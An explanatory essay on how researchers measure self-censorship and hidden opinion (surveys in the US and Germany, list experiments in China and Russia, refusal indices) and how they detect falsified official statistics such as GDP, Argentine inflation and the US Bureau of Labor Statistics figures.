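In 1954 the sociologist Samuel Stouffer asked Americans whether they felt "as free to speak your mind as you used to", and 13% said they felt less free. *Reluctance to Speak Your Mind* (Gibson 2025) reports that the share was 46% in 2020.

Stouffer asked his question in 1954, during the Red Scare, when Americans could lose their jobs over suspected communist sympathies, so it would be odd to conclude that the country was much freer then. Most Americans were not communists and had little to hide. In Gibson's theory, people hold back when they know that others disagree with them and might punish them for it, so someone who shares everyone else's views has no reason to hold back.

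The question also measures whether people feel less free than before, not how free they are. Someone who has been afraid all her life can truthfully answer that she feels as free as she used to. The question would therefore miss fear that had become permanent across a society, which is the case that matters most for lock-in.

Gibson compared surveys from 1987 and 2022 that both included large extra samples of Black Americans. In 1987, small minorities of both white and Black Americans felt less free than they used to, and the share was higher among Black Americans. By 2022, the share had risen by nearly 45 percentage points among white Americans, to about six in ten, but by only 14 points among Black Americans, to less than half.

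The pattern by age reversed too. In 1987, older Black Americans held back their opinions more than younger ones, while age made no clear difference among white Americans. In 2022, younger people of both races held back more than older ones. The young Black Americans of 1987 had spoken fairly freely, and people of their generation still did so 35 years later, which suggests that willingness to speak depends more on generation than on stage of life.

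Gibson also looked at people's willingness to share their political views with five audiences, including family, friends and co-workers. In 1987, 72% were willing to share them with all five, compared with 23.5% in 2022. The share of white Americans who were reluctant to share their views with co-workers rose from 12.8% to 57.3%, and the share of Black Americans from 23.1% to 43.9%.

Part of this rise could come from a change of method. In 1987 interviewers met people face to face and recorded a yes or a no. In 2022 most people answered online and could choose a degree of worry, and Gibson counted any worry as reluctance. Someone who was slightly worried might therefore have counted as willing in 1987 and as reluctant in 2022. People may also admit more to a website than to an interviewer. Gibson thinks the changes are too large for this to be the main explanation, and the similar rise on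 Stouffer's question supports him. The reversal between the races is more certain than the size of the rise, because in each year both groups answered the same questions by the same method.

Gibson suspects that growing hostility between political camps has made it riskier to speak. Hostility and self-censorship rose together over several decades, but the most hostile individuals did not censor themselves more than others in either 1987 or 2020. He concludes that self-censorship depends on how hostile a person's surroundings are, which his surveys did not measure.

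Self-censorship misleads a government most when one side keeps quiet more than the other. Suppose 55% of citizens privately want to change a law and 45% want to keep it. If half of those who want change keep quiet, but only a tenth of the law's supporters do, then 27.5% of citizens speak for the change and 40.5% speak against it. Only about 40% of those who speak want change, so a government that listened to all of them would wrongly conclude that most people wanted to keep the law.

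### Why German citizens and experts disagree

The Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asks people whether they can express their political opinions freely in Germany or whether it is better to be careful. In 1971, 83% felt they could speak freely, but in 2021 45% did. *Was ist Freiheit?* (Petersen, 2025) reports that the share who felt free to speak was 78% in 1991 and 63% in 2017, and has stayed between 40% and 48% since 2021. In October 2025, 46% felt free to speak and 44% thought it better to be careful.

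V-Dem's experts saw almost no decline in freedom of discussion in Germany. *Subjective Freedom of Speech* (Menzner and Traunmüller, 2022) notes that their rating has been 0.97 out of 1 since reunification in 1990.

Both results can be right, because the experts and the public are judging different things. V-Dem's scale measures what the authorities restrict or punish, so a German who fears losing friends can agree with the experts that the police will leave her alone. Petersen likewise thinks most people who feel unfree know that no law forbids them to speak, and are reacting to social intolerance.

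Menzner and Traunmüller describe the decision to speak as a comparison of costs and benefits:

value of speaking = b − c − p × s

Here b is the benefit of speaking, c is the effort it takes, p is the chance that someone will punish the speaker, and s is how bad the punishment would be. Suppose b is 5, c is 1 and s is 20. If the chance of punishment is 10%, speaking is worth 5 − 1 − 2 = 2, and the person speaks. If that chance rises to 30%, speaking is worth 5 − 1 − 6 = −2, and the person keeps quiet. If the punishment comes from friends or an employer, this can happen without any change in the law or government action.

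The Allensbach question probably exaggerates the problem. People can feel free to speak and still think it wise to be careful, but the question makes them choose. When Menzner and Traunmüller surveyed 5,116 Germans in 2021, only 20% agreed with the statement "People like me are no longer allowed to express their opinions freely in public", and 63% disagreed. But a flaw in the Allensbach question cannot easily explain why the answers to it changed so much after 1971.

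Menzner and Traunmüller have opposing political views and published their plan of analysis before collecting the data. They found that people were more likely to feel unfree if they held right-wing views, especially on immigration, if they distrusted elites, or if they supported the AfD, a right-wing populist party. In their model, the probability of feeling unfree was 37% for AfD supporters and 18% for everyone else. AfD politicians often claim that free speech is in danger, so some supporters may be repeating the party's message. Others may have turned to the AfD because they already felt nobody listened to them, and a single survey cannot show which came first.

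Education is an unreliable guide to whose perceptions of free speech are accurate. Menzner and Traunmüller reason that educated and well-informed people should have a more realistic view of it. In Germany these people feel freer to speak, so the researchers suggest that complaints about free speech may express a wider grievance. But Gibson found that more educated Americans self-censor more, so the same reasoning would lead to the opposite conclusion in the United States.

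### Asking what happened to people who spoke

Researchers can test whether people's fears are reasonable by asking about their experiences. *Meinungsfreiheit in Deutschland* (Traunmüller, 2026) did this in surveys of a panel recruited by random sampling. In January 2026, 29% of 4,153 respondents felt unfree or rather unfree to say what they thought in public, and 13% felt this way in private. A quarter had kept quiet at least once in the previous year because they feared the consequences.

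The surveys also covered what happened to people who had stated a political opinion.

| Consequence in the previous 12 months | Share of respondents | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp criticism | 20.0% | July 2025 |
| Being called "right-wing" or "extreme" | 11.8% | January 2026 |
| A personal attack on social media | 7.1% | January 2026 |
| Loss of friends or acquaintances | 4.0% | July 2025 |
| Trouble at work | 1.5% | January 2026 |
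| Legal trouble | 1.0% | July 2025 |

The low figure for legal trouble fits the experts' view that the German state rarely punishes speech. But 1% of Germans aged 16 to 75 is still about 600,000 people. Traunmüller also notes that Germany has tightened its law on insulting politicians, and that satirical posts about former members of the government led to a house search and a suspended sentence.

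People who had suffered many of these consequences were 47 percentage points more likely to feel unfree in public than people who had suffered none. In July 2025, 73% of AfD voters felt unfree in public, compared with 9% of Green voters. 45% of AfD voters said someone had called them extreme for stating an opinion, compared with 2% of Green voters. These results are evidence against the idea that AfD voters are only repeating a slogan, but they are not conclusive, because outspoken people attract more hostility and people who already feel persecuted may remember more of it.

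Traunmüller partly checked these reports by asking people whether they had punished others. In July 2025, 1.1% said they had reported someone to an employer over a political opinion, 0.7% had reported someone to the authorities, and about 15% had called someone right-wing or extreme. These figures roughly match what the targets of such treatment reported, so the experiences are unlikely to be imaginary. It is harder to judge whether they are a problem. Losing a job can silence someone, but sharp criticism is also free speech, and a society without it would correct very few mistakes.

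Traunmüller asked each person about only one topic, chosen at random. In January 2026, 36% felt unfree to talk in public about migration policy, 33% about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and 22% about sexual and gender diversity. The headline figure of 29% is the average across six topics.

Traunmüller describes the overall results as stable since March 2024, but the earlier surveys covered different topics, including climate policy and the economy. The share who felt unfree to discuss migration policy in public, the only topic in all three surveys, fell from 47% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and stayed there in 2026. The overall average can therefore stay steady even when answers on the most sensitive topic change considerably.

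### How one person can start a cascade

People who fear their neighbours will usually admit it in an anonymous survey, but people who fear their government may hide their fear and claim to support the government. Kuran argued that when many people do this, a regime can look secure until shortly before it falls.

Suppose ten people all privately want a change, but most will say so in public only after enough others have. One person will speak regardless, two will speak once two others have, and the remaining seven need 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 others to speak first. The first person speaks, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two people.

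If one of the people who needed two others reads some infuriating news and now needs only one, she joins the first speaker. Two speakers are enough for the next person to join, three are enough for the one after that, and so on until all ten are speaking. The average number of others that a person needed to see has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5.

The cascade is just as easy to stop. If the police arrest the one person who would speak regardless of what the others do, none of the other nine will speak, though they want the change as much as before.

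Kuran used this model to explain why the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone. Even a survey that people answered honestly would not have predicted the date, because the outcome depended on how many others had to speak out before each person would, which people may not know about themselves. An estimate of hidden discontent can show that a quiet public is not necessarily contented and that sudden change is possible, but it can't show when that change will come.

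Hidden opinions are not always better than public ones. Researchers have used indirect questions to study racism in the American South, where people may hide prejudice. A cascade could bring such prejudice into the open and make it more respectable.

Under this model, AI could also make an unpopular regime much more secure. If AI systems watched each citizen closely enough to find the few who would speak first, the government might only need to silence them, without changing anyone's mind or frightening the whole population. A doctrine that most people had privately abandoned could then last indefinitely.

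### List experiments

A list experiment lets researchers estimate how many people hold a sensitive opinion without learning whether any particular person holds it. To estimate support for the president, for example, researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. Each person in the first group reads three harmless statements, such as "I like spicy food", and reports how many they agree with, but not which ones. People in the second group do the same with a fourth statement added, "I support the president".

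If the average number is 1.80 in the first group and 2.45 in the second, the estimate is

2.45 − 1.80 = 0.65

so about 65% of people support the president. The groups are random, so apart from chance they should agree with the harmless statements equally often, and the extra 0.65 must come from the fourth statement.

This protection makes the estimate much less precise. If each group has 1,000 people and the standard deviation of the answers is 1 in both groups, the 95% margin of error is

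1.96 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.088

or about 9 percentage points. Support could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 74%. If researchers put the question directly to all 2,000 people and 65% said yes, the margin would be only about 2 points. A list experiment would need about 35,000 people to be that precise.

The protection can also fail when a critic of the president disagrees with all three harmless statements, because his answer of zero reveals that he does not support the president. Researchers therefore try to choose a set of statements that people are unlikely to accept or reject in full, for example by including two where people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. They also avoid statements that the authorities could check. An earlier list experiment in China found no preference falsification, but it used statements such as attending a sports match once a week, which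 an official could verify.

### Hidden opinions in China and Russia

Three political scientists ran two online surveys in China, in June and November 2020, with about 2,000 respondents in each. They asked about support for the government directly and then through list experiments.

| Statement | Agreement when asked directly | Estimate from the list |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent supports Xi Jinping's leadership | About 95% | 65–70% |
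| The government works for the people and responds to their needs | 90–94% | About 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 85–89% | Just over 50% |

They give the average gap as 28.5 percentage points in one place and 25.5 in another. Both figures are large, and the difference between them hardly matters because each list estimate has a margin of error of roughly 9 points. In a review of 21 studies, Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor found that people overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by 14 points on average. Timothy Frye and colleagues estimated Vladimir Putin's support at about 80% using lists and 87% using direct questions, a gap of only 7 points.

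When researchers asked directly, members of China's ethnic minorities were more likely than Han Chinese, the majority, to say they supported Xi. The list experiments also reversed this result, with support about 20 points lower among minorities than among Han Chinese. The government represses minorities more harshly, so they have more to fear from admitting opposition. A government that relied on direct polls would therefore learn less about their opinions than about those of the majority.

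The same surveys asked people whether they would join a protest against the government. In June, 64% said they would not, and 8% of those (about 5% of all respondents) gave fear as the reason. The list experiments put the share who would stay away out of fear at nearly 40%.

The researchers regard their estimates of 50% to 70% support as an upper limit, because some people may still have worried that the authorities were monitoring their answers. But list experiments can also produce estimates that are too low, because counting is harder than answering one question and people given a longer list may miss something. In the example with the president, if one person in ten in the second group overlooked a statement they agreed with, the average would fall from 2.45 to 2.35 and the estimate from 65% to 55%, even if nobody was afraid.

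Frye and colleagues ran list experiments in Russia again between late 2020 and mid-2022. Their estimates of Putin's support were 10 to 20 points lower than those from ordinary polls. They then tried placebo lists, in which people had no reason to lie about the added statement, and those estimates also came out too low. They concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested.

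Undercounting could explain part of the Chinese gap too, so 70% is not a firm upper limit. But an error of 10 points would still leave most of the gap. Undercounting also cannot explain the result on protest, because there the list produced a higher figure than the direct question. If people missed statements, fear was even more common than the list showed.

*Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) found gaps of 16 to 22 points in its own list experiments in China. The exact level of hidden opposition is therefore uncertain, but polls showing more than 90% support for the government are not believable.

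### Refusing to answer

People can also hide an opinion by replying that they don't know. Two political scientists used this to build a self-censorship index from the World Values Survey, which covers nearly 100 countries. They took the share of people who did not answer three questions about confidence in the government, democracy and human rights, and subtracted the share who did not answer three less sensitive questions, on topics such as life satisfaction. If 10% skipped the questions about the regime and 4% skipped the others, the index would be 0.06. The subtraction is meant to remove people who have no opinion or find surveys difficult.

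The self-censorship index averaged 0.022 in authoritarian countries and 0.014 in full democracies, a difference of less than one percentage point. China scored very high, but Singapore, Thailand and Zimbabwe had scores similar to those of democracies. The index had no clear relationship with how repressive a government was. The study concluded that these questions may not be very sensitive in many authoritarian countries, and that people may fake their support less often than scholars assume.

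A later simulation shows why the index could miss the worst cases. It assumes that a government prefers to hear strong support, then mild support, no answer, mild criticism and, last, strong criticism. Each simulated person weighs a dislike of lying against a fear of displeasing the government.

Suppose strong criticism counts as 1, no answer as 3 and strong support as 5. A strong critic's answer is then a weighted average of her true opinion (1) and the answer the government wants (5). Her answer moves toward 1 the more she dislikes lying, and toward 5 the more afraid she is.

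| Her fear, compared with her dislike of lying | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| One third as strong | (3 × 1 + 1 × 5) / 4 = 2 | Mild criticism |
| Equally strong | (1 × 1 + 1 × 5) / 2 = 3 | No answer |
| Three times as strong | (1 × 1 + 3 × 5) / 4 = 4 | Mild support |

As fear grows, a survey respondent who opposes the government first refuses to answer instead of criticising it, and then starts praising it. Refusals therefore rise under moderate repression and fall under heavy repression. In the simulation, a democracy, a mild autocracy and a harsh autocracy all scored 0.042 on the index. About 42% of people in each privately opposed the government, but in the harsh autocracy none of them said so.

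In Uzbekistan, less than 2% of people declined to say whether they had confidence in the government, and less than 3% said they lacked it. In Pakistan in 2001, many people did not answer, but more than half of respondents openly expressed little or no confidence. An index based on non-response would suggest that Pakistanis were more afraid to speak than Uzbeks, which is very hard to believe.

The simulation depends on the assumption that governments dislike silence. A person who declines to say whether she trusts the government reveals that she is probably not an enthusiast, so refusing is also risky where officials can withhold jobs or benefits from anyone who seems disloyal. If people thought that only open criticism was dangerous, critics could safely refuse to answer, and refusals would be a better sign of fear.

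The index and the list experiments also give different results about who hides their opinions in China. Refusals are most common among older, less educated and rural people, while Robinson and Tannenberg found the largest gaps among younger, wealthier and urban people. With both methods, women appear more likely than men to hide their opinions. Robinson and Tannenberg's online sample contained too many young city dwellers, but the methods may also be detecting different behaviour, since older rural people might refuse to answer questions that younger urban people would answer falsely.

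### A measure to track every year

In countries where people can safely admit to being afraid, the best yearly measure would be Traunmüller's question about whether people have kept quiet in the past 12 months because they feared the consequences. It covers a specific action in a fixed period, so unlike Stouffer's question, it doesn't depend on people remembering how free they felt long ago. It also excludes people who keep quiet out of politeness. With about 4,000 respondents and a result near 25%, the margin of error is 1.3 points, and a change of more than about 2 points from one year to the next would probably be real if the topics and interview method stayed the same.

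Freedom Forum's *Where America Stands* (2025) reports that 65% of Americans were afraid to speak freely, down from 71% the year before. The Steady State's *Afraid to Speak, Afraid for Democracy* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 54% hesitated to express political views because they worried about the consequences. The lower figure does not show a further fall, because the two organisations asked different questions.

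Most surveys are also too small to reveal much about minorities. The Freedom Forum survey had 813 respondents (Calvert 2025, *Fear of Speaking Out Online*), so a group making up 2% of the population would contribute about 16 people. SSRS's *Americans' lived experience with the First Amendment and free expression* (2026) describes a survey of 25,873 Americans, which would include more than 500 people from such a group. Sample size matters because the first people to notice a moral mistake may be a very small minority.

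List experiments are poorly suited to yearly tracking. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on a change between two years is about 12 points, so researchers would detect only a large shift. They are more useful every few years as a check on direct questions, with placebo lists to detect undercounting. Refusals are easy to count, but a drop in refusals could mean that people have become less afraid or too afraid to refuse.

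Expert ratings are a better yearly guide to very repressive countries than surveys, because they don't depend on frightened people answering honestly. A paper from the German Bundestag raises the question of whether self-censorship indices could measure "effective" freedom of speech, meaning what people can say without unreasonable disadvantages, as opposed to what the law allows. They could in a free country, but if a government became steadily more repressive, the number of people who admitted to keeping quiet would probably rise at first and then fall, as admitting it became dangerous. Researchers could therefore compare surveys with expert ratings, and treat a drop in reported self-censorship as a reason for alarm if experts were lowering their ratings at the same time.

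## Official statistics: tests for falsification and records of it

A government can learn that a policy is failing even if nobody dares to complain, as long as its statisticians record jobs, prices, harvests and deaths honestly. But honest figures can embarrass the people in charge. The social scientist Donald Campbell warned in 1976 that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

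Officials who falsify figures rarely admit it, so researchers compare official statistics with data the government doesn't control, such as satellite images or prices on shop websites.

### Night lights and reported growth

Countries usually become brighter at night as their economies grow, and satellites record the light. Governments compile their own figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, but they can't easily alter satellite records. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares reported GDP growth with changes in night-time light to test whether autocracies exaggerate their growth.

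The test asks whether the same growth in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. In simplified form, the model is

ln(GDPᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β ln(lightᵢₜ) + θAᵢₜ + λ(Aᵢₜ × ln(lightᵢₜ)) + εᵢₜ

where GDP is what country i reported for year t, light is its average brightness, and A is its score for autocracy, based on Freedom House's ratings. The term α removes lasting differences between countries, δ removes changes that affect every country in the same year, such as a new satellite, and θ allows autocracies to have higher or lower GDP at any level of light. Because the model uses logarithms, β is roughly the percentage by which reported GDP rises when light increases by 1%. The important term is λ, which shows how much that percentage changes with autocracy. If all governments were honest and light tracked the economy equally well everywhere, λ would be zero.

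Suppose night-time light grows by 10% in two countries, and the democracy reports 2% economic growth while the autocracy reports 2.7%. If the democracy is honest, the autocracy has exaggerated its growth by 35%. Martinez found a gap of this size in data from 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. Over 21 years, a country that grew by 2% a year but reported 2.7% would appear to have grown by 75% instead of 52%.

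The exaggeration also changes which political systems look successful. In a 2022 interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez said that the reported figures put five democracies among the 20 fastest-growing countries, while his adjusted figures put ten. People who think dictatorship brings faster growth may be more willing to give up elections.

An earlier version of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (2017), broke GDP into its parts to see where the excess was.

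| Part of GDP | Who else can check it | Larger response to light in autocracies? |
|---|---|---|
| Exports and imports | Trading partners, who keep their own records | No |
| Private consumption | Researchers who survey households | No |
| Investment | Few outsiders, because the figures rely on government estimates | Yes |
| Government spending | Few outsiders, for the same reason | Yes |

The timing also fits deliberate exaggeration. The gap was larger when growth was low and in the year before an election. Martinez looked at poor countries that could get grants and cheap loans from the World Bank as long as their income stayed below a threshold, which gave their governments a reason to look poor. In these countries, the gap appeared only after they crossed the threshold and lost access to the aid.

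### Objections to the night-light test

Night-time light seen by satellites is a weak guide to changes in an economy. *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, by John Gibson, Bonggeun Kim and Chao Li (2024), points out that newer satellites pass over at about 1.30 in the morning, after most restaurants and shops have closed. In one experiment, older satellites detected a bank of 1,000-watt lamps in a dark wilderness on only half the nights. In the best-known study of light and growth, changes in light appeared to explain 77% of the variation in GDP over time within countries, but this fell to 21% when Gibson and colleagues excluded the part explained by worldwide changes from year to year. In the United States, light has been declining while GDP has kept growing.

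The relationship also varies between countries. Roger's *Blinded by the Light?* compares Poland and Thailand, which had similar growth between 1992 and 2013 and whose data economists generally trust. Poland's light increased by a factor of 2.5 and Thailand's by almost 5.

Such differences are a problem for Martinez's finding only if they are related to autocracy. He checked many possible explanations, including the mix of industries, urbanisation, access to electricity and the quality of statistical offices, and none removed the gap.

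A less obvious possibility is that light is a clearer signal of growth in autocracies. Fiaschi, Parenti and Ricci (2026), in *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement*, show that when researchers use light to predict output in small areas, the relationship they estimate is

μ(1 − κ)

where μ is the true relationship and κ is the share of the variation in light that is only noise. Suppose κ were one third in democracies and one tenth in autocracies. The estimates would be 0.67μ and 0.90μ, and autocracies would seem to exaggerate their growth by 35% even if every government told the truth. Growth tends to be more volatile in autocracies, which could make the signal clearer there, but the difference in noise would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

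Wasteful spending could also explain part of it. GDP counts most government spending at cost, so a dictator who builds an unused airport can honestly report more investment, even though it leads to little further activity. Dictators may also build more before elections. But it is harder to see why wasteful spending would increase just as a country lost access to aid.

Estimating a separate relationship between light and GDP for each country can hide falsification. If a government multiplied its true growth by 1.35 every year, the extra growth would look normal for that country. Roger therefore predicts what each country's relationship should be from characteristics such as its income and location. With this method, he estimated that five African countries that had recently overhauled their GDP figures grew by 5.4% a year between 2003 and 2013, compared with the 7.5% they reported. Their governments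 did not necessarily lie, because reported growth can also rise when statisticians start counting existing businesses they used to miss.

Chan, Frey and colleagues (2019), in *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting*, estimated the relationship between night-time light and reported GDP growth separately for each of 132 countries. For the same growth in light, countries with the highest score for democratic accountability reported growth 1.9 percentage points lower than those with the lowest. The less cautious method of assuming one relationship for all countries gave a similar difference of 2.1 points. But when the researchers also took account of corruption, the quality of the bureaucracy, the rule of law and the government's stability, accountability no longer made a clear difference. These conditions tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which one keeps governments from exaggerating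 growth.

Chan and colleagues also found signs of exaggeration in democracies. When reported growth was 1 percentage point higher than estimates based on light, the share of people who intended to vote for the government was later about half a percentage point higher. They conclude that exaggeration wins votes. But some real growth, for example in office work, doesn't show up in light, and voters may have been rewarding that growth.

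The evidence that autocracies exaggerate more than democracies is fairly good, mainly because the excess is in the figures that outsiders find hardest to check. The size of the exaggeration is much less certain. In an earlier version of the paper, Martinez estimated it at 15% to 30% in the most autocratic regimes. None of these averages can be used to correct a particular country's figures.

Researchers can also compare places within one country. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source (2025)* ranks Chinese cities by night-time light and by reported GDP. If a city ranks 40th by light but 25th by GDP, the 15-place gap could be a sign of exaggeration. By this measure, exaggeration was lower where social media carried articles with specific figures about local GDP. Articles without figures made no such difference, perhaps because readers need an exact number before they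 can dispute it.

### Online prices in Argentina

Prices are easier to check than GDP because anyone can look them up. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, used supermarket websites to test Argentina's official inflation rate. From October 2007 to March 2011, his software recorded the daily price of every product on the website of a large supermarket in each of five Latin American countries. He averaged the price changes within each category, such as milk, then combined the categories using the official index's weights in every country but Venezuela. He compared the results with the official figures for the same kinds of goods.

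| Country | Average annual inflation online | Average annual inflation in official figures |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% |
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% |

Online prices also tracked official inflation over time in Brazil and Colombia. The results from the four other countries make the test convincing because they show that prices from one supermarket's website can give a roughly accurate measure of inflation. Cavallo got similar results for Argentina with a second retailer, with products under price controls, and with a basket of 45 basic foods.

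Argentina's official and online series rose and fell together, and both slowed during the 2009 recession. Cavallo found that dividing the online rate by three best reproduced the official rate. A test for strange movements in the official figures alone could therefore have missed the falsification.

A false price index also distorts other statistics. Governments use prices to decide who counts as poor, and using online prices instead of the official index raises Argentina's poverty rate for early 2011 from 9.9% to 25.9%. Economists subtract inflation from the growth in spending to measure how much an economy has grown. If prices throughout the economy had risen as fast as those online, Argentina's annual growth in March 2011 would have been 0.5%, compared with the 10% the government reported.

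Supermarket goods made up just under half of Argentina's index, so supermarket prices could not show whether officials were also falsifying the figures for rents or bus fares. A single shop may raise its prices earlier or later than others, so the monthly comparisons were less reliable than the annual ones.

### How governments have falsified statistics

These tests can show that a figure is probably false, but not how it became false. Historical cases show several ways this happens.

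Soviet statisticians counted honestly in the census of January 1937 and found 162 million people, fewer than the 168 million Stalin had claimed. The low figure was partly due to the famine of 1932–33, which had killed millions. Asked about religion, more than half of adults said they were believers, despite years of official campaigns against it. The government suppressed the results and had leading census officials shot or sent to camps. A new census in 1939 reported 171 million. Everyone who worked on it knew what had happened to the people who produced the 1937 results, so Stalin didn't need to dictate the new figure.

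During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials falsified harvest figures because they were afraid to report that they had failed to produce the impossible harvests Mao Zedong demanded. Chan and colleagues describe how officials at each level exaggerated the figures further, until the reported grain harvest for 1958 was 50% larger than the real one. Small exaggerations at each level could have produced an error this large. If officials at five levels had each added 8.5%, the total would have been 50% too high.

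The government then acted on the figures. Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes of grain, its officials report 150, and the state takes 30% of the reported harvest. The state then takes 45 tonnes instead of 30, leaving the villagers with 55 tonnes instead of 70. China also exported grain during the famine that followed. Sen argued that a free press might have exposed the shortage. The government had misled itself as well as the public, because its punishments kept it from getting the information it needed.

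Argentina's government took control of one part of its statistics office, INDEC. In early 2007 it removed the official in charge of the consumer price index, after the commerce secretary had pressed staff to reveal which shops they visited. Low official inflation made the government look competent and saved it money on bonds whose payments rose with the index. When private economists published higher estimates, the government fined them. Opposition members of Congress then began announcing an average of the private estimates, because parliamentary immunity protected them.

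Argentina's official price index lost credibility from January 2007, and a new government suspended it in December 2015. Cavallo and Bertolotto (2016), in *Serie completa de inflación de Argentina de 1943 a 2016*, filled the gap with online prices to build a continuous series. They could repair part of the record only because outsiders had saved the prices at the time, since past prices cannot be collected once shops have changed them.

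Greek authorities prosecuted Andreas Georgiou, a statistician who had corrected false figures. In 2009 the government first told the European Union (EU) to expect a deficit of 3.7% of GDP, and a new government later raised the estimate to 12.5%. The EU's statistical office concluded in 2010 that officials had deliberately misreported Greece's figures. That August, Georgiou, a former International Monetary Fund economist, took over Greece's newly independent statistics office. In November the office put the 2009 deficit at 15.4%, and the EU's statisticians accepted its figures.

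Opponents accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit to justify the harsh spending cuts lenders demanded. Prosecutors pursued him for years. He avoided conviction on the most serious charge, but in 2017 a court gave him a two-year suspended sentence because he had not put the deficit figures to a vote of the office's board. Under European rules, the head of a statistics office is supposed to decide alone on statistical methods and results, so that no vote can change a figure. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had violated his right to a fair trial.

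By the time of his conviction, the EU accepted Greece's figures, and a night-light test would have found nothing wrong with an accurate deficit figure. But other statisticians could see that they might spend years in court if they corrected a false number.

### The dismissal at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics

On 1 August 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the main US figures on jobs and inflation. That morning the bureau had reported weak job growth for July and lowered its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. Trump called the figures "rigged", according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. He gave no evidence, as Mutikani (2026) reports in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*.

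The bureau corrects its errors through revisions of this kind. Every month it asks about 120,000 businesses and public bodies how many people they employ, and many reply late. Suppose 60 of every 100 employers reply on time and report that their workforces have grown by 0.1% on average. In a country with 160 million jobs, the first estimate is a gain of 160,000. Another 30 employers of similar size then report an average fall of 0.1%. The average for all 90 is a gain of about 0.03%, so the estimate drops to about 53,000, though nobody has manipulated anything.

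The bureau later checks its estimates against tax records that cover nearly every job. In September 2025, a month after the dismissal, it announced that this check would probably lower its count for March 2025 by 911,000 jobs, or about 0.6%.

The size of an agency's revisions is a poor measure of its honesty, because an agency could avoid revisions by waiting months to publish or by leaving known errors in place. Both would make it harder for the government and the public to notice a recession. The direction of revisions is more useful. If first estimates regularly looked too good before elections and the agency lowered them afterwards, that would be reason to suspect political pressure.

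Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticised the bureau, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans opposed it. The bureau's longtime deputy, William Wiatrowski, ran it for a year. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had worked there since 2015, by 51 votes to 47. Matsumoto promised that career staff would have to approve any change in methods, and that the bureau would announce changes in advance and publish the research behind them.

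There is no evidence that anyone has manipulated the bureau's data. The bureau kept reporting job losses in some months of 2025 and 2026, as well as a jump in inflation. Hours before Matsumoto's confirmation, it published the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's firing.

However, the bureau has weakened. Mutikani reports that more than a third of its senior positions were vacant at the start of 2026. The bureau has collected fewer consumer prices and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. Because a government shutdown interrupted its surveys, it never published an unemployment rate for October 2025, the first such gap in its history. The administration had also disbanded outside committees that advised the bureau on its methods.

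If fewer employers reply on time, or the bureau lacks the staff and money to follow up with them, its first estimates will be less accurate and its revisions larger, which will give politicians more opportunities to call the figures rigged. The administration plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy. Erica Groshen, who led the bureau from 2013 to 2017, welcomed Matsumoto's appointment but fears that the plan will extend to statisticians. If it did, a president could replace the statisticians who calculate the figures as well as the head of the bureau.

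### Measuring the independence of statistics offices

The main international standard is the United Nations Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, a set of ten rules from 1994. Under them, statisticians should choose their methods on professional grounds, explain them publicly, and be free to object when people misuse their figures. But a government can endorse the principles and still ignore them. The UN General Assembly endorsed them in January 2014, when Argentina's consumer price index was still discredited.

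The World Bank's Statistical Performance Indicators score countries from 0 to 100 in five areas: how people use data, the services statisticians provide, the statistics they produce, their sources, and their infrastructure, which includes laws, skills and money. Many of the items record whether a country has something, such as a recent census or an up-to-date classification of industries. One item records whether the country's statistics law complies with the UN principles. Because this item measures only the law, the score could stay the same even if a president dismissed the chief statistician for reporting bad news.

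Scores like these measure capacity, not independence. A statistics office without enough money or staff will make mistakes in both directions, while one under political pressure will tend to make mistakes that please the government. Roger's review of earlier research offers some evidence for this. In 30 countries with poor statistical capacity, reported growth often differed greatly from growth estimated from night-time light, but the differences averaged about zero.

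A more capable bureaucracy doesn't seem to prevent falsification either. Chan and colleagues found no evidence that autocracies with better bureaucracies exaggerated less. Argentina's statisticians knew how to measure inflation, but the government still falsified the index. A skilled statistical office may even produce more believable false figures, such as an inflation rate that rises and falls at the right times but is always too low.

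Promises to publish data in a standard way are also uncertain evidence. In an earlier version of the paper, Martinez found no sign of exaggeration among autocracies that had signed up to what was then the IMF's strictest data standard. But signing up is voluntary, so governments with little to hide may be more willing to do it.

Reviews of individual agencies come closer to measuring independence. In *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2024), the American Statistical Association examined the 13 main US statistical agencies, including their budgets, staff and legal protection from political interference. It found the legal protection uneven and called for stronger laws. For example, the law gives the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics a four-year term but allows the president to end it early, a weakness that a reader could have seen a year before Trump used it. Such reviews take a lot of work,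 and because each covers only one country, they can't show whether American statisticians are safer than those elsewhere.

A more useful international measure would record what happens after statisticians publish bad news. Researchers could count how often a government dismisses, demotes or prosecutes the people responsible, though a low count could be misleading because some statistical offices may never risk displeasing the government. Researchers could also record whether ministers see figures before publication and whether outsiders may legally publish their own estimates.

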